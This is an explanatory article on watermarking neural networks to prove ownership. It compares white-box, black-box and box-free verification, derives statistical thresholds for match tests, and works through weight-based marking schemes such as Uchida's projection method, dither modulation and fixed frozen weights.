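# White-box, black-box and box-free watermarking of neural networks: how the verifier's access sets capacity and applicability

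## What an ownership watermark is and what a verifier may be able to see

An ownership watermark is a hidden mark that the owner of a neural network places in it to recognise copies later. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the design has the whole product. Watermarking comes from photographs, music and film, where rights holders hide a faint signal in the file. Researchers began applying it to neural networks in 2017, at first mostly to networks that classify images.

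People copy trained networks because training is expensive, requiring data, hardware and specialists, while copying costs almost nothing. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 190 contributions, puts the cost of training the language model GPT-4 at $12 million. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) cites about $40 million.

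Owners lose control of their models in two main ways. Some ship the whole model to customers, and Sun and colleagues regard these files as at high risk even though around 60% of providers use licences or encryption. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell its answers by the query. A rival can collect enough answers to train a surrogate model, a new network that imitates the original without containing any of its weights. No defence reliably stops either kind of theft, but a watermark gives the owner something to look for afterwards in a suspect model. If each customer receives a differently marked copy, the owner can also trace a leaked file to the customer who leaked it.

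Fingerprinting, a related technique, leaves the network unchanged and compares two models by the distinctive traits they already have. Because anyone can take a model's fingerprint, not just its owner, Sun and colleagues think the technique suits auditing authorities better than individual developers.

### Embed, extract, decide

Watermarking schemes share three steps. Before the first step, the owner picks a secret key and a message. The key might be a matrix of random numbers, a set of odd-looking input images or a small neural network. The message is usually a string of bits or a list of answers the model should give.

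The owner usually embeds the message in the network during training. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures the network's errors on its task. The owner adds a second loss W, which measures how far the message read out with the key differs from the intended one, and minimises L + λW, where λ sets how much the mark counts relative to the task. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, explain that owners do this rather than edit the finished weights because it would be hard to estimate how much an edit harmed the network. Embedding works because networks have many more weights than their tasks require. Many settings of the weights therefore perform about equally well, and the added loss guides training towards one that also carries the message.

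To extract a watermark, the verifier runs a secret procedure, the extractor, on the suspect model. Sun and colleagues require that, with the right key, the extractor return roughly the right message from the marked network and from altered copies of it. If the key is wrong or the network was trained independently, it must return something unrelated.

The verifier, who may be the owner, a court expert or a trusted third party, then treats the suspect network as a copy if the extracted message matches the owner's closely enough. The match need not be perfect, since thieves and ordinary users alter models, and how close it must be to count as evidence is a statistical question. Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) point out in *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* that finding the watermark does not by itself establish who owns the network. That depends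 on the protocol around the watermark, which may, for instance, require a certification authority to authenticate it.

### Three kinds of access

The extractor needs something to work on, and what a verifier can get hold of varies a great deal.

In white-box verification, the verifier can read a model's weights, run the model, and record its activations, the intermediate values that hidden layers produce as an input passes through. A company can do this if its weight file turns up on a public download site, but most thieves keep the file private. Without a leak, Sun and colleagues note, the verifier usually needs an enforcement agency that can compel disclosure.

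A rival may sell predictions from a model that behaves suspiciously like the company's own. In black-box verification, the company cannot see inside the model, but it can pay to send inputs of its choosing and study the answers, which may be full lists of probabilities or only labels. Most black-box schemes use a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs for which the owner has trained the network to give prearranged answers. The weakness of this approach is that the rival runs the server and so controls the answers.

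In the remaining case, the company finds pictures on a social network that look like the work of its own image generator. It has no account for querying the generator, and does not know which server made the pictures or what inputs produced them. If the generator hides the mark in everything it makes, the extractor can still read it from a picture. This is box-free verification. *What Can Discriminator Do?*, a 2023 paper on generative adversarial networks or GANs (image generators that learn by competing against a second network, the discriminator), defines it as checking outputs only, without choosing the inputs. Barni's 2023 lecture slides, *GAN fingerprint for active detection/attribution of fake media*, call it "joint DNN and media watermarking", where DNN means deep neural network. The phrase fits because the mark has to survive changes to the network as well as any compression and editing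 of the picture.

A verifier who holds the weights can also run queries, and one who can run queries can also collect ordinary outputs. A scheme's label therefore describes the least access it needs. A verifier can read a box-free mark in all three situations above, but can read a mark in the weights only in the first. Buying a few ordinary images from a rival's service and checking them still counts as box-free, because the check doesn't depend on which inputs the buyer chose. In *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023), for example, the verifier may take images from an online service or gather them from the internet.

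### Static or dynamic, zero-bit or multi-bit

Li and colleagues also divide watermarks by where the extractor looks. A static watermark is stored in the weights as fixed values, whatever input the network receives. A dynamic watermark appears in how the network behaves on particular inputs. Both are physically in the weights, since the network's behaviour comes from them.

White-box watermarks can be static or dynamic, but black-box watermarks are always dynamic. Static watermarking is often called "white-box watermarking", as Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) remark in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, another version of the paper on fixed weights. Static marks are indeed white-box, because the verifier needs access to the weights to read them. But a dynamic mark can also be white-box if it appears in the activations of a hidden layer. If it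 appears in the network's final answer, a black-box verifier can detect it through queries. Box-free marks are closest to dynamic ones, though they do not quite fit the definition because they appear on every input and not just a chosen few.

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, argue that static marks are impractical for protecting ownership because checking them requires access to the weights. That is a fair objection when a rival keeps the model on its own server, but static marks may still be practical when the model file has leaked or a court can order its disclosure.

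Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. A verifier can only detect whether a zero-bit mark is present, and must know beforehand what to look for. A multi-bit mark carries a message that the extractor can read without knowing it in advance. N bits can encode 2^N different messages, so twenty bits would in principle be enough to give each of a million customers a different mark. Li and colleagues note that any multi-bit scheme can also serve as a zero-bit one. However, zero-bit marks generally survive changes better.

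| Access the scheme needs | What the verifier examines | Static or dynamic | Usual message |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights or activations | Either | Zero-bit or multi-bit |
| Black-box | Answers to chosen queries | Dynamic | Mostly zero-bit |
| Box-free | Any ordinary output | Dynamic, on every input | Mostly multi-bit |

Capacity, in the last column, does not always increase with access. A box-free verifier has the least access to the suspect model but commonly reads a longer message than a black-box verifier, who can choose the model's inputs. The usual explanation is output entropy, the amount of information an output carries given its input. An image can carry a much longer hidden message than a class label.

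### Capacity against fidelity and robustness

Watermark designers work within a three-way trade-off, which Li and colleagues adopt from the older field of media watermarking and draw as a triangle. Capacity is the number of message bits the mark carries. Fidelity is how well the marked network still does its original job. Robustness is how well the mark survives changes to the model, such as further training or pruning (setting some weights to zero), or to its outputs. The three conflict because the obvious ways to make a bit robust, spreading it over many weights or adding redundant bits that correct errors, use up room that could have held more message.

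Barni's slides give an example with all three quantities. The owner put a 100-bit mark into StyleGAN2, a face generator, and the extractor read 99.75% of the bits correctly from its pictures. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 5.28 to 6.16, so the pictures were slightly worse. The extractor still read 92% of the bits correctly after blurring, but only 65% after heavy JPEG compression, where guessing would give 50%.

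Robustness can't be described by a single number. In its work on neural network watermarking, MPAI, a standards body for AI-based data coding, therefore asks for each type of modification and its range, such as random pruning at 25%.

Tondi and colleagues argue that the trade-off triangle is looser for marks in the weights. A mark in a photograph has to stay faint because people look at the photograph, but a mark in the weights only has to leave the network performing well, and networks tolerate a few odd values. In principle, an owner could write a message of unlimited length into a single enormous weight and freeze it during training. Because a thief would spot such a weight at once, Tondi and colleagues add secrecy as a fourth corner, turning the triangle into a tetrahedron. The more the mark has to blend in, the harder it is to meet the other three requirements. The older rule still applies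 to box-free marks, because they are carried by a picture that has to look right.

Comparing capacity between the classes takes some care, because a hundred trigger images and a hundred readable bits are different quantities. Sun and colleagues observe that "capacity" can mean the number of trigger samples or the length of a bit string in weights or outputs, and that the theoretical upper limit is hard to obtain.

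### What the thief holds is a separate matter

"White-box" and "black-box" also describe attackers, which causes a lot of confusion. For example, Fei and colleagues offer a box-free watermark that resists white-box attacks, where "box-free" refers to what the verifier sees and "white-box" to what the thief holds. The verifier's access and the thief's access vary independently, as the assumptions in three of the works above show.

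| Work | What the thief has | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The marked weights and the original training data | The suspect model's weights |
| Choi and colleagues | The marked weights, or a surrogate built from queries | Answers to secret queries |
| Fei and colleagues, insider or hacker | A full copy of the model | Images only |
| Fei and colleagues, outside customer | Answers from the owner's service | Images only |

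The third row is difficult for owners because a thief with the weights can retrain or prune the model in private and then make only its outputs public. Fei and colleagues found that papers on box-free marking had rarely considered this. Those papers had mostly tested whether the mark survived image processing, but further training by the thief turned out to remove the marks easily.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a thief who only ever had query access trains a surrogate, which has new weights and may have a different network design. Even if a court orders full disclosure of the surrogate, the expert will probably find no mark in its weights, because the thief never copied the marked weights. Sun and colleagues judge marks in a network's internal parts generally vulnerable to this sort of imitation.

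### Where the names came from

Researchers developed these schemes before the terminology for them. According to Fei and colleagues, Uchida and colleagues published the first white-box scheme in 2017, researchers then turned to trigger inputs because verifiers rarely get the weights, and Yu and colleagues made the first multi-bit box-free scheme for GANs in 2021.

The survey by Li and colleagues, also from 2021, sorted schemes into white-box and black-box by the data that the extractor can reach. Fei and colleagues cite that survey for a "widely accepted" split into three, but its taxonomy has no box-free class. The omission is understandable because nearly all the schemes that Li and colleagues reviewed were for image classifiers, whose output is a label.

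In their paper on large payloads, Tondi and colleagues list box-free watermarking alongside white-box and black-box, and tie it to models whose output has "a large enough entropic content". They also write "free-box" at one point, so the term had perhaps not settled. Sun and colleagues call the same situation "no-box" and describe it as an extension of ordinary data watermarking to networks. By 2026 Yao and colleagues could present the three classes as standard background, but they cite the same three works as examples of both black-box and box-free methods, which suggests that the distinction is still unclear in practice.

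White-box marks are usually said to carry long messages that few verifiers ever get to read. Black-box marks are said to suit models behind online services but to convey little more than yes or no. Box-free marks are said to require the least of the verifier but to work only for models with large, rich outputs, which most accounts take to mean models that produce images. Yao and colleagues call them "particularly suitable for image generative models". This last claim looks the weakest, since Sun and colleagues include machine translation, which produces text, among the typical applications of no-box verification.

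## How a match is counted and when it is evidence

An unrelated model will match part of the owner's message by chance, since two random strings of bits agree in about half their positions. The verifier therefore has to know how much agreement chance alone can produce, and the same calculation gives this for all three kinds of access.

### The test

The extractor returns n symbols, and the verifier counts the positions where they match the n symbols in the owner's record. The symbols are usually bits in white-box and box-free schemes, and class labels, one for each trigger, in black-box schemes.

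Suppose the suspect model has nothing to do with the owner's. Each symbol then agrees by luck with some probability r, the chance-match rate. For a fair bit, r is 1/2. If the symbols agree or disagree independently of one another, the number of lucky matches M follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of t or more matches is

P(M ≥ t) = Σ (n choose j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j), summed over j = t, t + 1, …, n.

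Here (n choose j) is the number of ways to pick which j places agree, and the rest of each term is the probability of any one such pattern. The verifier chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, the probability of accusing an unrelated model, and sets the threshold to the smallest t that keeps the sum below that rate. With the observed count in place of t, the formula gives a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would match at least as well.

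If the extractor reads all 256 bits of a mark correctly, the sum has only one term, (1/2)^256, or about 10^−77, so luck is not a serious explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 148 matching bits, or 58%, would have been enough.

Fei and colleagues run this test on a single picture, with r set to 1/2. *Smark* (2025) applies it to a 100-bit mark in synthetic speech. *ActiveMark* (2025), which marks the activations of vision models, leaves r as a general probability because bits read from activations are not necessarily equally likely to be 0 or 1.

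A stricter threshold makes the verifier miss more real copies. How much this matters depends on how well the mark has survived. In *Smark*'s tests, any threshold between 62 and 97 matches out of 100 kept both missed copies and false matches low. *CycleGANWM* (2022), a box-free scheme for a network that translates one kind of picture into another, reports an average of 50.6% correct bits for unmarked pictures and 97.7% for marked ones, which are easy to tell apart. In another case the marked pictures averaged only 58.6%, and there the verifier does better to pool several pictures. But an extractor may tend to return the same string from every unmarked picture. A chance match on one picture would then recur on the others, so ten pictures would not supply ten independent tests.

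A false-positive rate also applies to a single comparison. An owner who checks a thousand unrelated models at a 1% rate will accuse about ten of them. Tracing a leak is harder still, because the owner compares one extracted message with every customer's. With random 100-bit messages and a threshold of 63 matching bits, the false-positive rate is 0.6%, so about 6,000 out of a million innocent customers would match.

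### Three quantities called capacity

In its simplest sense, capacity is the payload, the number of bits or triggers the owner embeds. Li and Wang (2022), in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, count how many owners' keys fit into one model when each key uses a fixed number of triggers. They injected up to 1,000 triggers, and the model still answered them correctly, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs limited capacity.

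A second meaning is the number of bits the verifier can still read correctly after someone has altered the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, treat the watermark as a noisy channel between owner and verifier. They define its capacity as the information that gets through under the worst alteration costing the model no more than a given loss of performance. If L is the number of embedded bits and ε the worst bit error rate such an alteration can cause, then

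capacity ≤ L · (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

With no errors, H is 0 and all L bits are usable. At ε = 1/2, the extractor does no better than guessing, so H is 1 and none are usable. Capacity falls steeply between these points. At a 10% error rate, 256 embedded bits carry at most 136 message bits, and the owner needs an error-correcting code to recover even those.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many bits an owner must embed to keep 1,024 bits, about the size of a standard digital signature, readable. They tested a ten-class image classifier and assumed that the remover had both the weights and the secret key. With the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which stores the message in the weights, the owner needed about 1,600 bits to keep 1,024 readable in every altered copy within 1% of the original's performance, and about 3,600 for copies within 3%. A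 stealthier variant needed about 3,900 even at 1%. These are probably underestimates, since a more effective remover would lower the capacity further.

The third meaning is strength of evidence, which the p-value measures. It can stay high when almost none of the message is readable. For a heavily compressed picture from Barni's face generator, with 65 of its 100 bits read correctly, the three quantities come out very differently:

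- The owner embedded 100 bits.
- At most 6.6 bits are still readable, too few to pick one customer out of a hundred.
- The p-value is about 0.002, which is fairly good evidence that the mark is there.

Conversely, a mark that carries no message can be strong evidence. If the owner draws labels at random for 100 triggers and a ten-class model returns all of them, the p-value is 10^−100, which is stronger evidence than a perfect match on 256 bits.

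MPAI uses both standards in its evaluation tables. It counts one kind of weight mark as retrieved when the match is significant at the 5% level, and another when no bit is wrong. One lightly embedded mark of the second kind had a quarter of its bits wrong when read from a small image classifier. The message was not recovered correctly, but if the mark had 256 bits, the p-value of the match would still be below 10^−15.

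### A hundred triggers and ten classes

Suppose a verifier runs 100 triggers through a model that sorts images into ten classes, and an unrelated model is equally likely to give any of the ten labels. The chance-match rate is 1/10, so an unrelated model would match about 10 triggers on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The probability of 18 or more matches by chance is 0.01001, and the probability of 19 or more is 0.0046. The verifier therefore needs 19 matches for p below 0.01, so a thief could spoil 80 of the triggers and the remaining 20 would still be enough to identify the model.

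Each match is stronger evidence when there are more classes. *DAWN* (2019), a scheme that plants triggers among the answers a prediction service returns, gives an example with 256 classes and 70 triggers. Even if the verifier tolerates errors on 80% of the triggers and so requires only 14 matches, the probability of passing by chance is below 2^−64.

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) checked this rule in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. Their classifiers store each class as one very long vector, but the test needs only the predicted labels. For each of four datasets, they ran 36,000 trials, querying marked and unmarked models with 50 triggers from unrelated keys, and counted how often a false claim passed at the 1% level.

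| Classes | Matches needed out of 50 | Calculated false-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| 10 (two datasets) | 11 | 0.94% | 0.93% and 0.97% |
| 26 | 7 | 0.29% | 0.28% |

The calculated rates fall short of 1% because matches come in whole numbers.

### When the chance rate is not 1 in 10

Unrelated models do not give every label equally often. Choi and colleagues fed 10 million random inputs to an image classifier with ten classes. It put 99.62% of them in a single class, and five classes never came up. In a model with 100 classes, one class took 94.33% of the inputs and 49 never came up. Many triggers look like noise, so the same bias applies to them. For any one trigger, the chance-match rate is close to 1 if the owner's label is the class the model gives most often, and close to 0 otherwise.

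This does the most harm when the owner gives every trigger the same label, because an unrelated model may then match nearly all or none. In *SoK*, a comparison of eleven schemes, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on unmarked models. They generated 100 keys of 100 symbols for each scheme, tried them on 30 ten-class models, and set each threshold at the 5% level. The threshold was a 15% match rate for triggers with random labels. For noise-covered images that all shared one label, it was 49% at the least favourable setting.

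Random labels solve most of the problem. Poursiami and colleagues point out that if the owner draws each label uniformly and independently of the suspect model, it will match the model's answer with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, even if the model gives some answers far more often than others. Measured thresholds are close to those predicted from the binomial's mean and standard deviation. For random labels, the predicted threshold is 14.9% and the measured one is 15%. For the weight mark of Uchida and colleagues, the prediction is 58.2%, and Lukas and colleagues measured 58%.

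The guarantee fails if anyone picks the triggers after seeing the answers. *DAWN* describes how a false claimant with access to two models could collect inputs on which they disagree and present one model's answers as a watermark. Every symbol would match, but the p-value would be invalid. The owner must therefore be able to prove that they fixed the triggers and labels beforehand.

Other schemes tie the expected answers to the original model, so the verifier has to guess how often an unmarked model would match them. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, use images close to the border between two classes. They assume that an unmarked model picks the expected side half the time, and accept a claim with fewer than 42 wrong answers out of 100, which means at least 59 correct. On models trained on ImageNet, a large collection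 of photographs, Lukas and colleagues found that the 5% threshold for this scheme could be as high as 72 correct answers. In that case, a verifier who accepted 59 would accuse unmarked models far too often. For BlackMarks, which encodes bits in groups of classes, the figure was 81.

### ChainMarks' estimate, checked

Directly measuring a few dozen unmarked models can show what happens one time in twenty, but not one time in ten million. Choi and colleagues therefore use two phases of random sampling (a Monte Carlo method) to estimate the odds for each class of a particular model, and calculate the probabilities of rare events from those odds.

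They begin with the 10 million random inputs and record the share that falls in each class. Some classes never come up, but their probability is tiny, not zero. To estimate it, they keep feeding in random inputs until one lands in any of the missing classes. In the 100-class model this took 11,531,629 further inputs on average over 50 runs, so the 49 missing classes have a combined probability of about 1 in 11.5 million. They divide this probability equally among the missing classes and scale the other shares down so that the total is 1.

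Each trigger now has its own chance-match rate, the estimated probability of the class the owner assigned to it. Choi and colleagues treat the triggers as independent trials with unequal probabilities and approximate the number of chance matches with a normal distribution. For 100 triggers and ten classes, the probability they calculate for a chance result falls from 0.16 at 11 matches to 0.0015 at 12 and 2.5 × 10^−12 at 14. They conclude that 14 matches out of 100 are enough for an ownership claim.

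By contrast, the simple binomial with r at 1/10 gives an unrelated model a probability of 0.12 of reaching 14 or more matches. Both calculations have an average of 10 matches, but the ChainMarks figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 3 for the binomial.

The difference depends on whether the owner's list of labels contains the class the model predicts most often exactly as many times as expected. Suppose an unrelated model puts nearly every noise image in the class "frog". If exactly ten of the 100 labels are "frog", the model will score very close to ten every time, and a score of 14 would be very unlikely. ChainMarks takes its labels from the owner's digital signature, whose digits are effectively random. The number of "frog" labels therefore varies between signatures, with a standard deviation of 3, and about one signature in eight contains 14 or more. Someone with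 such a signature would score about 14 on this model despite having no connection to it.

Choi and colleagues' formula for the average adds up the probabilities of the actual labels, but they then replace the sum with 100/10, which is right only on average over many signatures. So 14 matches out of 100 is not a safe general threshold. For a claimant with random labels, the chance of 14 or more matches is the binomial figure of 0.12, and p falls below 0.01 only at 19 matches. A verifier who wants to exploit the model's bias should count the favourite-class labels in the actual list, or look at which triggers matched. Four matches on classes that the model almost never picks are stronger evidence than ten on "frog". Even for a perfectly balanced list, the normal curve makes the chance of 14 matches look too small. Calculating directly from the reported 99.62% share puts it nearer to 10^−7 than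 to 10^−12.

Choi and colleagues also suggest that an owner can reveal only the first 20 triggers and claim the model if at least 14 match. This rule is very strict because its p-value under the simple binomial is about 2 × 10^−10, while 7 matches out of 20 would already give p below 0.01. Both rules use the number 14, but the odds of passing by chance differ by a factor of more than half a billion.

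The weak threshold matters only in borderline cases. Across the attacks Choi and colleagues tried on the ten-class model, an average of 67% of the triggers still matched. The binomial p-value for 67 matches out of 100 is below 10^−40.

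## Reading a mark from the weights

The tests above start from a string of extracted bits. When the mark is in the weights, a single matrix multiplication can extract this string. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed an extractor of this kind, and most later weight marks are variations on its scheme.

### From weights to bits

Their network was an image classifier built from convolutional layers. Such a layer holds a set of filters, small blocks of weights that slide over the picture or over the previous layer's output. The layer they marked most often has 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights each, or 36,864 weights in all. To read a mark from it, the verifier takes three steps:

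1. Average the 64 filters position by position. This gives a list w of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers. After averaging, the order of the filters no longer matters. That is useful because a network computes the same thing with a layer's filters in any order, as long as the next layer matches.
2. Multiply w by the secret key, a matrix X with one row per message bit and one column per entry of w. Row j gives one number, the projection p_j = Σ X_ji · w_i, summed over i.
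3. Read bit j as 1 if p_j is zero or more, and as 0 if it is negative.

To write the mark, the owner adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty first turns each projection into a value between 0 and 1, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−p_j)), and then compares it with the intended bit b_j using the cross-entropy

W = −Σ [b_j · log y_j + (1 − b_j) · log(1 − y_j)], summed over the bits.

The owner then trains as usual to minimise L + λW, with λ = 0.01 in these experiments. This is the standard way to train a single-layer classifier, except that the matrix X stays fixed and the "input" w changes. The gradient of W with respect to entry i of w is proportional to Σ (y_j − b_j) · X_ji. Each bit's term is large while the bit is wrong and shrinks once its projection is well on the right side of zero, so the mark interferes little with the rest of training.

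Uchida and colleagues used a message of all 1s. With a random key this loses no generality, because changing the sign of a row of X turns a 1 into a 0, and a random row and its negative are equally likely.

### Why a random key hides best

"Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks" (2017) compared three kinds of key by embedding 256 bits in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

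| Key | What each bit depends on | Test error | Remaining penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | | 8.04% | |
| Direct | One entry of w | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | The gap between two entries | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | All 576 entries, in random proportions | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

All three keys returned every bit correctly. The network marked with the random key classified seven more pictures out of 10,000 correctly than the unmarked network, which is best read as no measurable loss of accuracy.

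The keys differed much more in their effect on the weights. The direct key produced a new peak near 2 in the histogram of the layer's weights, and the difference key drove most weights away from zero in both directions. Anyone who plotted the weights would notice either change. The random key hardly changed the histogram.

Suppose the owner wants all 256 projections to have size c. With the direct key, 256 of the averaged weights must themselves have size c. With a random key, a typical entry of w needs to be only about 0.04c, because each projection adds up small contributions from all 576 entries.

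### What survives ordinary changes

Further training on CIFAR-10 caused no bit errors, and neither did moving a marked network from another photo collection to CIFAR-10. When Uchida and colleagues pruned the marked layer by setting its smallest 65% of weights to zero, all 256 bits were still correct, and at 80% only two were wrong. Small weights add little to a projection, so removing them barely changes the reading. For comparison, work on compressing two well-known classifiers had pruned between 16% and 78% of the weights in their convolutional layers.

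*Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the same work, adds a case where the mark disappears. A surrogate trained with the same design had a test error of 8.40%, close to the original's 8.05%, but 54% of the bits extracted from it were wrong, as with an unrelated network.

### How many bits fit

Uchida and colleagues also varied the length of the message and the layer that carried it. The three layers have 576, 1,152 and 2,304 entries in w. The table gives the network's test error in each case.

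| Entries in w | 256 bits | 512 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 7.97% | 8.47% | 8.43% | 8.17% |
| 1,152 | 7.98% | 8.22% | 8.12% | 8.93% |
| 2,304 | 7.92% | 7.84% | 7.84% | 7.75% |

"Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks" concludes that the number of bits should stay below the number of entries in w. Each bit places one condition on w, and with more conditions than entries the problem is overdetermined, so either the penalty or the test error rises.

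That is a sensible working rule, but the hard limit is higher. Nagai and colleagues also list bit error rates for these twelve cases, and eleven are zero, including the one with 1,024 bits in 576 entries. The exception was 2,048 bits in 576 entries, where 28% of the bits were wrong. The rule would be exact if each projection had to equal a particular value, but a bit only needs its projection to have the right sign, which is a much weaker condition.

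Thomas Cover solved the equivalent problem of separating points with a plane in 1965. If the matrix has T random rows and w has M entries, the share of T-bit messages that some choice of w can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than M heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. That share is close to 1 while T is well below 2M, exactly one half at T = 2M, and falls towards 0 beyond it. With 576 entries, nearly every 1,024-bit message is possible, but only about 8% of 1,200-bit messages and almost no 2,048-bit messages are.

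In *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) tried longer messages with Uchida's scheme on the same network design, and their results fit this limit well.

| Entries in w | Twice that | Longest message read perfectly | Next length tried | Bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 1,200 | 15.67% |
| 1,152 | 2,304 | 2,048 | 2,400 | 12.46% |
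| 2,304 | 4,608 | 4,096 | 4,800 | 11.88% |

An owner should still not plan on two bits per entry. In the smallest layer, the remaining penalty rose from 0.0008 at 512 bits to 0.067 at 1,024, which left many projections close to zero, where a small change can flip their bits. Li, Tondi and Barni also had to retune the penalty to fit 1,024 bits into 576 entries. With Uchida's original setting, 7.32% of the bits were wrong and the test error was 12.11%, compared with 8.73% for their unmarked network. In ResNet-50, a different classifier, 1,000 bits in 576 entries gave 12.85% errors.

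The maximum message length depends on the length of w. Averaging reduces the layer's 36,864 weights to the 576 numbers in w, and the message has to fit into those.

### Writing the mark into a finished network

Owners might prefer to add a mark after training, as people do with photographs. Uchida and colleagues tried this by looking for the smallest change to w that would let the bits be read correctly. They minimised half the squared distance between the new and old w, plus λ times the penalty.

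| Weight on the mark (λ) | Bits wrong | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1% | 8.04% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 8.52% |
| 10 | 0% | 10.57% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.00% |

No setting worked, because by the time every bit was correct, the network was making nearly a third more mistakes than before. A small change in the weights did not reliably mean little harm to the network.

A short period of further training with the penalty switched on solves the problem, because the ordinary loss repairs any damage as it occurs. A network marked this way had a test error of 7.70%, compared with 7.66% for one given the same extra training without a mark. The method also works without the original labels if the network's own predictions serve as targets (7.75%, compared with 7.86%). An owner can therefore train one network in full and then produce a separately marked copy for each customer.

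### Longer messages with a striped reading rule

Li, Tondi and Barni kept the averaging and the random key but changed the last step, which turns a projection into a bit. In Uchida's scheme a positive projection reads as 1 and a negative one as 0, so a projection that starts at −8 and should read as 1 has to move by 8. Li, Tondi and Barni instead used spread-transform dither modulation, a technique from media watermarking that divides the number line into narrow stripes that read alternately as 0 and 1. With their settings, each stripe is about 0.31 wide, so no projection is more than 0.16 away from a stripe with the right value.

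The method uses the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−α·sin(βp))), with α and β both set to 10, because sharp stripes would have no slope for training to follow. The function swings between almost 0 and almost 1 as the projection p grows, and the verifier reads a bit as 1 when the function's value is at least one half.

The limit of two bits per entry does not apply here, because the bits no longer depend on which side of a single boundary a projection falls on. The striped rule gave no errors at the three lengths where Uchida's scheme had failed. Li, Tondi and Barni then spread 8,400 bits over all three layers, which have 4,032 entries between them. They recovered every bit correctly, and the test error was 8.19%. With Uchida's rule, 13.10% of the bits were wrong and the test error was 9.75%.

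Narrow stripes make the mark easier to damage, because a small disturbance can push a projection into the neighbouring stripe. The loss looked minor in the paper's own tests. Both marks could be read perfectly after further training on the same data. The striped rule began to fail when random pruning reached 70% of the layer, while Uchida's still held, but the network was already much worse at its task by 30%.

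Tondi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the striped rule, later got much worse results for both schemes on another classifier, DenseNet-40. Neither scheme held up after ten more rounds of training on 70% of the original data, although Uchida's still had fewer than 10% of its bits wrong at the shortest length, 128 bits. After transfer learning, which means retraining a network for a different task, at least 17% of the bits were wrong with Uchida's scheme and about half with the striped rule. Yao and colleagues, however, found at least 92% of Uchida's bits intact after retraining two other classifiers on new image sets. How well a weight mark survives seems to depend on the network and the retraining at least as much as on the scheme, so a robustness figure from one network is weak evidence about others.

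### Fixing the marked weights before training

Tondi and colleagues designed a scheme to survive transfer learning. Before training, the owner uses a secret key to pick n positions among the network's weights and generate n random values x for them. Each message bit controls a block of S positions, where S is the spreading factor. If the bit is 1, the owner writes the block's values unchanged, and if it is 0, with their signs reversed. These weights stay frozen while training adjusts the others.

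To read a bit, the verifier multiplies each weight in the block by its original value x, adds the S products and checks the sign of the sum. Directly after training, the sum equals plus or minus the sum of the squared original values, so there are no errors. Later retraining changes the marked weights, but these changes partly cancel in the sum, while the contributions from the mark all have the same sign and add up.

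A larger mark lasts longer but is easier to spot, so the values have to look like ordinary weights. Tondi and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. They found that ordinary weights roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. If its scale is s and the marked weights have average magnitude γ, the divergence is

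log(2s) + γ/s − h,

where h is the entropy of the marked weights, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable they are. Once the owner has fixed γ, only h depends on the shape of the distribution, and the shape with the highest entropy for a given average magnitude is again the Laplace distribution. The best disguise is therefore to draw the marked weights from the same family as their neighbours. With equal scales the divergence is zero. Marked weights 1.5 times as large raise it to about 0.09, and doubling them raises it to about 0.31.

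An experiment with XceptionNet, a network with about 21 million weights, shows the effect of spreading. The network carried a 256-bit watermark and was trained to tell real faces from generated ones, then retrained to tell cats from horses.

| Weights per bit | Layers used | Bits wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16.79% |
| 3 | 1 | 4.69% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.17% |
| 18 | 2 | 0% |

The longest message was 2,048 bits. In DenseNet169, which has about 13 million weights, 40 frozen weights per bit were enough to read it without error, even after the network was retrained from traffic signs to CIFAR-10. The mark used 81,920 weights, or about 0.6% of the network. Accuracy usually stayed near that of the unmarked networks. The clearest exception was XceptionNet, where a 1,024-bit mark filled 70% of two layers and raised the error from 0.55% to 4.4%.

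This scheme cannot mark a finished network, because the mark has to be there before training starts. An owner who wanted a different message in each customer's copy would have to train the network again for each one.

### Reading by subtraction

*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) writes the mark into an already trained network in seconds. The method comes from mobile telephony, where many phones can transmit on the same frequency because each multiplies its signal by its own code. Each message bit gets a secret code of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each weight that carries the mark. The owner multiplies each code by its bit (+1 or −1) and by a small strength γ, then adds all the results to those weights.

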